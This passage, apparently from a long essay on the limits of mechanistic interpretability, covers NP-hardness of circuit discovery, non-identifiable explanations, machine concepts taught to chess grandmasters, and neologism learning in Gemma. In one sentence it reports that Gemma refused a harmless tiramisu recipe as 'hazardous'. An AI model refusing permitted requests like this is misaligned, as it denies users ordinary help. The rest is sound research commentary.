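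Even if we settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest, no tractable method can guarantee one within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest size as we like in return for more time, unless some widely believed conjectures are false. Under the same conjectures, no tractable method can be very likely to give the right answer on any given network. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, argues that such results contradict a common hope in cognitive science, that being able to observe and alter every part of a network makes it easier to understand.

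Explaining a network's output in terms of its inputs can be hard as well. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) analyses the problem of finding the smallest part of an input that fixes the output regardless of the rest. This is easy for a single unit, because we can rank the inputs by how strongly each one favours the actual output and add them in that order until the remaining inputs can't change the output. In a multilayer perceptron, the importance of one input can depend on all the others, and the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Adolfi and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

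### A weaker request

The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. To find one, a researcher can put a network's units in any order and imagine removing them one by one. The complete network gives the right output on the chosen input and an empty one does not, so at some point removing a single unit changes the output from right to wrong.

A researcher can find such a point without trying every step. She removes the first half of the units and tests the rest. If the output is still right, she removes half of the remainder, and if it is wrong, she puts half of the removed units back. Each test halves the range left to search, so a million units require about 20 tests. She ends up with a circuit that works and a unit whose removal breaks it.

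The drawback is that every other unit in the circuit may be unnecessary. If the unit whose removal breaks the circuit comes early in the order, the "circuit" could be nearly the whole network. A well-chosen order makes this less likely but does not guarantee a small circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that some existing methods succeed because they in effect search for quasi-minimal circuits. For instance, a 2023 method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues goes through a network's components and removes each one whose absence makes little difference. This would explain why the method produces interesting circuits quickly, and why those circuits sometimes contain unnecessary parts or stop matching the network on other inputs.

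### Trained networks are not arbitrary

An NP-hard problem can still be easy in most cases that arise in practice. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on NP-complete problems with very large numbers of variables, and researchers could translate the NP-complete circuit problems in the table into a form these programs accept. The hardness proofs rely on networks built to be difficult, and they show only that no method is fast on every network, if the usual conjecture that P ≠ NP is true.

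Training might produce networks with more helpful structure, as it did with the addition network. Nanda and colleagues found that network's mechanism by noticing waves in its activity and working out what the waves were for, rather than by testing every subset of its 512 middle units.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might be easier than the worst case, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often disagree or find circuits that do not match the network. Redundancy might help. If many circuits support the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, but researchers then have several competing explanations to choose from.

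Adolfi and colleagues' results on multilayer perceptrons also matter for anyone looking for circuits of individual units in a transformer, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. The objection that the results concern only multilayer perceptrons is therefore a weaker one.

Considering only realistic inputs may not help much either. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies questions about which parts of an input explain an output when a second model identifies which inputs are realistic. If the network is a multilayer perceptron, its own complexity still determines how hard the whole problem is. This too is a worst-case result, so it does not apply to every network and every set of realistic inputs.

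*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that showing a single input to be unnecessary is in general as hard as showing that an NP-complete problem has no solution. Known structure can still make such a proof practical. In one example, a program for recognising digits divides each image into 16 blocks, with four possible values each. It needs only 11 blocks to give the same answers on 510 test images as it does with all 16, but 15 to do so over all 4.3 billion combinations of values. Simas established this without trying every combination, because the program was a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, and each branch covers many combinations at once. A neural network does not come with such branches, so someone would first have to find comparable structure in it.

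### Circuits with provable guarantees

Researchers can now prove that some circuits match small networks over a whole range of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) start with a complete network and check its parts one at a time, removing each part that the circuit can do without. To check a part, they pair the circuit with the full network and give both the same input. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount, both for the original images and for every image that differs from them only slightly. These ranges contain infinitely many inputs, so the verifier uses bounds on the outputs instead of testing each input.

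They compared this with a version that tested only a sample of inputs, using 100 circuits for each set of images. With the verifier, all the circuits matched throughout the range. The others did much worse but took far less time:

| Images | Circuits that matched throughout, using samples | Time using samples | Time using the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
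| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger. For the photographs, they had about 19 parts on average, compared with 16 for the others.

Removing parts one at a time can also make unnecessary parts look necessary. Suppose a circuit has three units, one that copies input *b* and two that each copy input *a*, and its output is 1 if an odd number of them are on. The two copies of *a* cancel out, so the output always equals *b*. Removing any one unit can make the output wrong, which suggests that all three are needed, but removing both copies of *a* leaves it right. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding units to a circuit that gives the right output never makes the output wrong, and they describe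 conditions that guarantee this property.

They also looked for the smallest possible circuits, using a standard solver for a related NP-complete problem. In some runs, they found a circuit and proved that no smaller one would work. This is good evidence that the search can succeed on small networks even though it is NP-hard.

The guarantees cover only inputs close to the chosen images. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers cannot yet handle the most advanced models, but they expect their method to extend to larger networks as verifiers improve. How far it can scale depends partly on whether large trained networks have structure that a verifier can use.

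### A limit on machines as well as people

Another kind of mind might escape cognitive closure, which would depend on how a particular kind of mind forms concepts, but NP-hardness is a property of the problem and applies to any investigator that must search step by step, including an AI system. In the same amount of time, a machine a million times faster than today's could test every subset of units in a network only about 20 units larger. Quantum computers would help more, since the best known quantum search could cover 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities in about 2⁵⁰ steps, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

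An AI system could still explain networks that people have failed to explain, for instance by recognising structure they missed. If it proposed a circuit for one input, people could run the circuit once to check that it gave the right output. They would need a proof to verify that the circuit matched the network on every input, and in the worst case even the shortest proof might be too long for any computer to check.

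## When several explanations fit the same network

The search for a short explanation can also fail because it produces too many. If several pass every test, there may be no reason to prefer one over the others.

Evidence underdetermines a theory when the same evidence fits a rival theory equally well. Newton believed in absolute rest, but his own laws imply that everything would look the same if all the stars, planets and measuring instruments were drifting together in one direction at a steady ten kilometres an hour. No observation could therefore distinguish the theory that the universe is at rest from the theory that it is drifting.

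Several explanations can fit the same network either because we lack the evidence to decide between them or because there is no fact about which is right. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, but nobody will ever know it because the evidence has gone. In contrast, most physicists now think there is no fact about whether the universe is drifting, because their theories do not include absolute rest.

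Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the standards of explanation.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards single out one explanation of a network. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

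Even this simple rule allows different algorithms. One checks that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. Another checks whether the first is up without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such algorithms, built from simple logical steps, and searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and kept those that still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in the circuit as a logical step, by treating some of its activations as 0 and others as 1. They found 85 perfect circuits, with about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.
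- **Algorithm first.** They took two of the algorithms and looked for units that matched the intermediate steps under activation patching. They found 159 ways of placing the algorithms in the network that predicted the result of every patch. Both algorithms passed.

An even smaller network shows how the same units can have two interpretations. Let *a* and *b* be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. The network has two hidden units:

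- *s* = *a* + *b*
- *t* = 3 − 2*a* − 2*b*, or 0 if that is negative

Its output is 6 − 3*s* − 2*t*, and the lamp is on if the output is above 0.5.

| Switches | *s* | *t* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both up | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To interpret the units as logical steps, we have to decide whether an activation of 1 counts as high or low, and either choice gives an account that fits the whole table. If it counts as high, *s* means "at least one switch is up", *t* means "not both are up", and the lamp is on when both units are high. If it counts as low, *s* means "both are up", *t* means "both are down", and the lamp is on when neither unit is high.

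An intervention distinguishes the two accounts. Suppose both switches are up and we overwrite *s* with 1. On the first account, *s* is still high, so the lamp should stay off. On the second, *s* has gone from high to low, so the lamp should come on. When we do this, the output rises to 3 and the lamp comes on, as the second account predicts. That account also correctly predicts the result of every other swap of this kind.

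In the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, interventions did not settle which explanation was correct. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

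These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different units, but a network could carry out the same step in two places. The circuit-first search also tests only whether a circuit works alone, not whether the complete network relies on it. The more serious result is that two different algorithms passed the intervention test.

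It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, which suggests that making a network bigger does not remove the problem.

### Translations that do the work themselves

In large networks, the steps of an algorithm rarely correspond to single units. Researchers therefore often translate a layer's activations into a new set of numbers and look for the steps there. The translation has to be reversible so that they can change one of the new numbers, translate back and run the rest of the network. An algorithm that correctly predicts the results of such changes is called a causal abstraction of the network.

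A simple translation might only rotate the numbers, just as we could give a position in Manhattan by distances along its streets and avenues instead of distances north and east. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if the translation can be as complicated as we like. Any algorithm for a task then counts as a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

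- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The second assumption means that every layer contains all the information about the input, so a complicated enough translation can compute any step of any algorithm from any layer. When a researcher changes that step, the third assumption guarantees that some activations would produce the output the algorithm predicts, and the translation can be designed to supply them. The match then results from how the translation was designed, so it doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm.

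Philosophers know this problem from arguments about computers. In 1992 John Searle claimed that, by a loose enough standard, the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's steps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply that a system runs an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations, so we have to say which translations we allow.

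Sutter and colleagues also trained translations to see whether the problem arises in practice. In one task, a language model had to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". With a complicated translation, an algorithm for this task matched models with random weights almost perfectly, although those models could not do the task. Another task was to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, with the objects identical in both pairs or different in both. For a small network with random weights, the match was over 80 per cent.

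This is strong evidence that a high score does not show that a network has learned an algorithm. But the translations scored low when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. The proof establishes only that a suitable translation exists, and does not guarantee that anyone can find one that works on new inputs. Testing explanations on unfamiliar inputs should therefore rule out some false ones, though not necessarily all.

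### Restricting the translations

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations. Researchers usually choose linear ones, which can rotate and stretch the activations but not bend them. In the task with the names, linear translations gave a near-perfect match only once the model was fully trained, as we would expect if the match reflected something the model had learned.

A network may not store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored each symbol's position in the size of a signal, which a linear translation would miss. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a step of an algorithm non-linearly, but nobody has shown that none does. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because strict limits on the translation may hide what a network does, while loose ones let researchers find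 almost anything.

Even linear translations can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) started with a rule that no competent English speaker follows: a verb is singular after "man" and plural after "woman". They found a linear translation under which a language model seemed to follow this rule. The model's activations distinguished men from women, and changing them in another way made a plural verb more likely, but the link between the two came from the translation rather than the model.

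They found the same problem with a more plausible hypothesis about addition. Adding 27 and 64 to get 91 involves carrying a 1. When the researchers used a translation to replace the carried 1 with the 0 from 18 + 11, the model answered 81, which is the sum without the carry. But when they deleted the part of the activations that the translation used, the model's accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model could have compensated in some other way, but it probably did not rely on that part.

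This result shows the danger of relying on one test. The swap suggested that the researchers had found where the model carries the 1, but the deletion suggested that they had not.

Simplicity does not always decide between explanations that work equally well. The two accounts of the staircase network have three logical steps each, so neither is simpler by that measure. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments either, and they ask whether it would be reasonable to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit. What counts as simple also depends on the concepts we use, as with the network whose multiplication looked complicated until researchers described the numbers by their exponents.

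Even settling on one algorithm may not be enough to explain a network fully. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm can agree exactly with a network under interventions without showing where the network represents each step. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the same network can be matched to the same algorithm in more than one way.

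### Whether the ideal explanation is unique

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers have a single explanation to aim for. They call it the ur-explanation, the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

They adapt an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made about science. Putnam said that it would be a miracle if theories that were far from true kept making successful predictions, so our best theories are probably close to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this reasoning twice:

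1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle if their internal representations did not correspond to anything in the world, so networks contain ur-explanations.
2. If a researcher's explanation accurately predicts a network's activations in every layer, and the activations pass the tests for being representations, it would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

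They conclude that the ur-explanation exists and is unique, but neither step of their argument supports uniqueness. If two rival explanations predicted the activations equally well, the second step would support both. Predictive success is also no miracle if someone has trained a flexible translation to produce it, as the experiments on random networks show.

Requiring an explanation to predict the activations themselves helps rule out some explanations. Neither logical account of the staircase network predicts whether *s* will be 0, 1 or 2. A better account is that *s* counts the switches that are up. Both logical accounts seemed to fit because the count determines whether at least one switch is up and whether both are.

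A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would be unique, but a useful explanation has to leave things out, and what it should leave out depends on its purpose. Many philosophers therefore accept that one phenomenon can have several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying the network. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability may still be like classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions using different variables. For a simple pendulum, the Lagrangian uses the angle and how fast it changes, while the Hamiltonian uses the angle and momentum.

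Many physicists regard these as two ways of writing one theory, because they can translate one into the other. Explanations of a network that are related in this way can both be correct. The two logical accounts of the staircase network conflict, because they predict different results when we overwrite *s*.

### What an internal state refers to

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Pointing will not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but he would first have to translate "same", and he could adjust that translation to suit either meaning. Quine concluded that nothing settles what the word refers to, a view known as the inscrutability of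 reference.

Demichelis (2024) applies this to AI in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, a French article published in English in 2026. One example is an image classifier that learned about wolves from photographs that all showed snow. Demichelis argues that, for this classifier, "wolf" might as well refer to the snow. Demichelis also follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that a rule cannot fix how to apply a word, because people would need a further rule to apply the first. Demichelis concludes that there is no hope of making such systems completely transparent.

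The wolf example does not support such a strong conclusion. We can show the classifier a wolf on grass and a snowy field with no wolf, and see which one it labels "wolf". These photographs separate wolves from snow, which the training photographs did not. The argument about rules also seems to concern what makes an answer correct. A network's weights and input determine its output, so it does not have to interpret a rule first. Researchers can explain that process, as they largely have for the network that adds by turning.

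Quine's own example is harder to answer. If a unit is active for every picture of a rabbit, it is also active for every picture of undetached rabbit parts, so no picture could show which of the two it detects.

Mistakes raise a similar problem. Suppose a classifier labels wolves correctly but also labels huskies in snow as wolves. We could say that one of its internal states represents wolves and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "wolf, or husky in snow" and is always right. Both descriptions fit all its activations. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we may sometimes have reason to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits the network less exactly, for instance because it makes better predictions or because the larger system treats departures from it as errors. Another reason might be that the trainers wanted a wolf detector. But these reasons depend partly on the classifier's surroundings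 and on what we want from the description, so we couldn't decide by studying the weights alone.

### Whether there is a fact to find

If two explanations lead to different predictions about what a network would do with some input, or after some intervention, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers may not know which, but they could find out by running the network on a case where the predictions differ. This is a limit on knowledge, and often only a practical one, though such a case could be very hard to find if there are too many possible cases to try.

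If two explanations agree about every activation, every input and every intervention, it is hard to see what could make only one of them true. I think there is no fact about which one is right, just as there is no fact about whether the whole universe is drifting through space. A network's weights already determine everything it computes, so a hidden "real" algorithm that no test reveals would have nothing left to explain. It would differ in this way from the unobservable causal powers that some readers of Hume believe in, which are supposed to explain why events happen as they do.

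Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted differ from both cases. Each of the 85 circuits computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed, so it would be a mistake to call one of them *the* circuit. If a shelf has three brackets and any two would hold it up, an engineer can know everything about the brackets and still be unable to say which two are holding it up.

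## Whether networks use concepts that people cannot learn

Even if only one explanation fitted a network, people might be unable to understand it, because the network might use concepts that they lack. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that surprised him and the commentators, and it went on to win the game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that AlphaGo may have based this move on a general concept that people have not yet identified.

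### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts that a network uses (machine concepts) from the concepts that people understand (human concepts). Some concepts are both. For example, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without seeing any human games.

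Other machine concepts are unfamiliar to people, who might learn some of them with effort or a good explanation. Any that people could never understand, just as monkeys could never understand electrons, are alien concepts. These limit what researchers can explain only if the network's behaviour depends on them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts as both incomprehensible to people and "effectively untranslatable" into human concepts, but people could still learn a concept that is untranslatable. For example, words cannot convey the taste of cinnamon to someone who has never had it, but that person can learn it by tasting some.

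They conjecture that few alien concepts, if any, are vital to how AI systems behave. They call a general form of this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It concerns any intelligence with "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class", and it has two versions:

- The strong principle: "everything important for the behaviour" of such an intelligence is human-understandable.
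- The weak principle: "most important behaviour" of such an intelligence is human-understandable.

The weak version refers to the majority of the important behaviour. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, concise explanations and memory aids.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for either version. They say that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak version is true.

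The principle is also currently too vague to prove. Ayonrinde and Jaburi model it on Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers. Under the principle, minds in the same explanatory complexity class can understand one another, just as computers can imitate one another, but nobody has worked out how to tell which class a mind or a network belongs to. If the class were defined as everything that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition.

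"Most" is undefined too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest it could refer to the share of variation that people can explain. But a feature that accounts for very little of the variation in a model's activity might still determine whether the model obeys a dangerous request.

The field probably depends on the principle less than they suggest. Researchers explained how a network adds modulo 113 without knowing whether people could understand most of what larger networks do. Researchers could go on explaining particular behaviours even if the weak principle were false.

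### Teaching chess champions

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles.

AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations of the game, guided by a neural network. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with others it rejected, and looked for a pattern of activations that was stronger throughout the chosen one. Suppose a layer had only three units, with activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 after the chosen move and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 after a rejected one. Multiplying these by 0, 1 and 0 and adding the results gives 0.9 for the chosen move and 0.3 for the rejected one. The researchers treated a set of multipliers like this as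 a concept. The layers they studied had 16,384 units each, and their method favoured sets in which most of the multipliers were zero.

They concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This was meant to pick out concepts that the program had learned late in its training. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

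1. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the later one in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
2. They tested whether the concept was new to people, by checking whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

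Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests.

Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

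| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's move weakened the defence of Black's king enough for White to trade the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. Without the pawn's move, that trade would have left White losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

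The results suggest that people can learn a network's concepts even when nobody has put them into words. The grandmasters never saw a name for any concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear exactly what the positions illustrating this concept have in common. The grandmasters had to learn it from examples, the way people learn the taste of cinnamon.

But the study was small, and scores rose for only 8 of the 13 concepts, with 3 unchanged and 2 lower. Schut and colleagues say the lesson might simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they think this is unlikely to matter much with players who look for such moves anyway. A comparison group who studied other difficult puzzles would have tested this better. The researchers made a similar comparison with the student program, which learned less from random positions than from positions that illustrated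 a concept.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose giving machine concepts names. A language model represents each word it reads as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary and use it in requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer". They pair each request with an answer that fits the concept and one that does not. Training then adjusts only the new word's embedding to make the fitting answers more likely, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

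They tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google. Gemma never produced an answer of the right length when asked for 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, but it often did when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right number, whereas 10 random guesses give a 69 per cent chance. Another new word, meant to increase variety, made Gemma's guesses much less repetitive.

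These experiments taught human concepts to a machine, while a third tried to teach people a machine's concept. Gemma scored its own answers to a set of questions, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. People can get some idea of what Gemma scores highly by reading what it writes in response to the word. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused, saying that some recipes are hazardous. The word had a small effect on the scores. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when Gemma was asked to make them "extremely" the word, and 3.2 when it was asked to make them "extremely not" the word.

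Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. They also asked Gemma what each word meant. To check its replies, they replaced the new word with Gemma's description, summarised by another model, or with a synonym that Gemma had suggested, and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In these results, 0 per cent is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100 per cent matches the training examples:

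| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked about as well as the words themselves, which gives hope that models can explain their own concepts. But some of the synonyms made little sense to people. In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from another model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. People can use "lack" to get short answers without understanding why it works, so controlling a model with a word does not show that they have learned the model's concept.

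Most of these concepts were also ones people already had. One exception was the concept of an answer to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, which a reader could not easily judge. Gemma gave such answers 67 per cent of the time when the researchers used a new word to ask for them, compared with 28 per cent when they showed it five examples instead. Gemma learned this concept well enough to use it, but nobody tested whether people could do the same.

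### What a language model can put into words

A model can describe only some of what goes on inside it. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea of a global workspace from a theory in neuroscience, which holds that people can report and reason about only a small part of what their brains process, while the rest goes on automatically.

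MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains how Gurnee and colleagues looked for something like a global workspace in a language model. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern of activations tends to make the model mention Paris later, whatever the text is about, that pattern counts as ready to be put into words. They call the set of such patterns the J-space, and argue that it functions like a workspace.

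Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space lies within a band of the model's middle layers. Both neuroscientists helped develop the workspace theory, and Gurnee and colleagues revised their own report partly in response to the pair's questions, so the commentary is not an independent check. The company Apolo writes on its blog that the J-space accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in the activations. Most of the model's processing therefore falls outside what it can report.

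The rest of the processing is not necessarily alien, in the sense of being impossible for people to understand, because the lens measures only what the model can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the unreported processing to the circuits in a reader's brain that control breathing and posture, which physiologists can study even though nobody can describe them by introspection. Similarly, researchers worked out most of the method used by the network that adds modulo 113, although the network cannot describe it.

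If a model could report everything it did, people would have a convenient way to start learning its concepts. Without such reports, researchers have to use interventions and mathematics, which are slower and can fail to rule out competing explanations.

### Image patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provided the best-known evidence that networks use something people don't. A photograph of a dog can be changed so slightly that nobody notices, yet the classifier labels it a cat. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

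Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers make these mistakes because they rely on "non-robust features". These are patterns in ordinary photographs that predict the right label very well, but people cannot make sense of them and tiny changes can reverse them. In one experiment, they altered photographs so that a classifier would give them the wrong labels, then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. The training set would have looked full of mistakes to a person, with dogs labelled as cats. But the new classifier did well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned something from the altered ones that also holds for real cats.

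An invisible pattern of changes to an image can have a large effect on a unit in a network. Suppose the unit has 10,000 inputs, each the brightness of one point in the image on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If we brighten each point with a positive weight by 0.01 and darken the others by the same amount, no single change is noticeable. Each change raises the unit's total by only 0.001, but together they raise it by 10.

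Later papers disagree about how strange these features are:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are. If they were as useful as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, and the paper concludes that they do not meet this standard.
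- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use these features at all, and result from blind spots in one particular network's weights.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite adversarial examples as a reason to think that the gap between human and machine concepts will never close. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that classifiers can use patterns that people do not see. But people can understand things they cannot see, such as ultraviolet light. Researchers can measure an invisible pattern in an image, amplify it until people can see it, and test how the classifier behaves without it. A pattern would be unlearnable only if people could not understand it even with this help. The shortest description of some patterns may be a list of thousands of small changes in brightness, but then the obstacle to understanding them would be the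 length of the description.

### Telling an alien concept from an untaught one

A concept that people learn isn't alien, but they may fail to learn one because the lesson was poor or they had too little time. Scores were lower after the lesson for two of the chess concepts, but with about four puzzles at each stage, one slightly harder puzzle could have caused the drop. A grandmaster who has every concept she needs may also miss a move that AlphaZero found by looking further ahead.

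Comparing different learners would provide better evidence. Suppose a small network learned a concept from 50 examples, while people who had practised for years still did no better than chance, even with instruments to show them the relevant patterns and computers to do the arithmetic. Their failure would suggest that people cannot form the concept, but would not prove this, because someone might later find a better way to present the concept. For example, networks that multiply looked much harder to understand before researchers thought of describing the numbers by their exponents.

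A network computes each of its features from the input by arithmetic, so every feature has a definition in terms people know. This is a reason to doubt that any machine concept is completely untranslatable. The definition might have a billion steps, and nobody would understand the feature by reading it. But people would lack only a short, usable definition, whereas McGinn's closure would leave them with no way to approach the concept at all. They could not generally prove that no short definition exists, for the reason Chaitin discovered.

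We cannot infer from the successes so far how common alien concepts are, because the researchers selected cases in which learning was likely. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples, and chose some of the world's best chess players as students. Any alien concepts would have been among the most likely to be removed at the first stage, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of candidates, although many of those were probably familiar already or applied to only one position. The researchers also searched only for concepts that could be represented by a weighted sum of activations.

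Chess is also a favourable subject because players can see the whole board, share a vocabulary developed over centuries, and can use a strong program to check whether a move was good. People trying to learn a concept that a language model uses to judge whether someone is lying might have none of these advantages.

The image studies have the opposite bias. Researchers who make adversarial examples limit the changes to ones that people will not notice, so they are likely to find patterns that people cannot see.

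A fairer test would be to choose features at random from those a network relies on and try to teach each one to people. The share they learned would give a rough minimum for how much of that network people can understand, since a better teacher could have taught them some of the others.

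## How much current methods explain, and how much is needed

Even if people could learn every concept a large language model uses, they would still have to work out what the model does with them. Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025 and tried on one of its commercial models, gives some idea of how far researchers have got.

### Tracing a model's steps

Most large language models have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one word to another, and the layers between them process the information at each word. A single unit in a processing layer often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activation hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got round this by building a more readable substitute for those layers. In outline, they did the following:

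1. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the processing layers, using features of which only a few are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them.
2. They ran the model on one prompt and added a correction wherever the substitute's output differed from the original's. They left the attention layers as they were.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. For instance, an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 contribute 3.
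4. They discarded whatever contributed little, and grouped features with related meanings.
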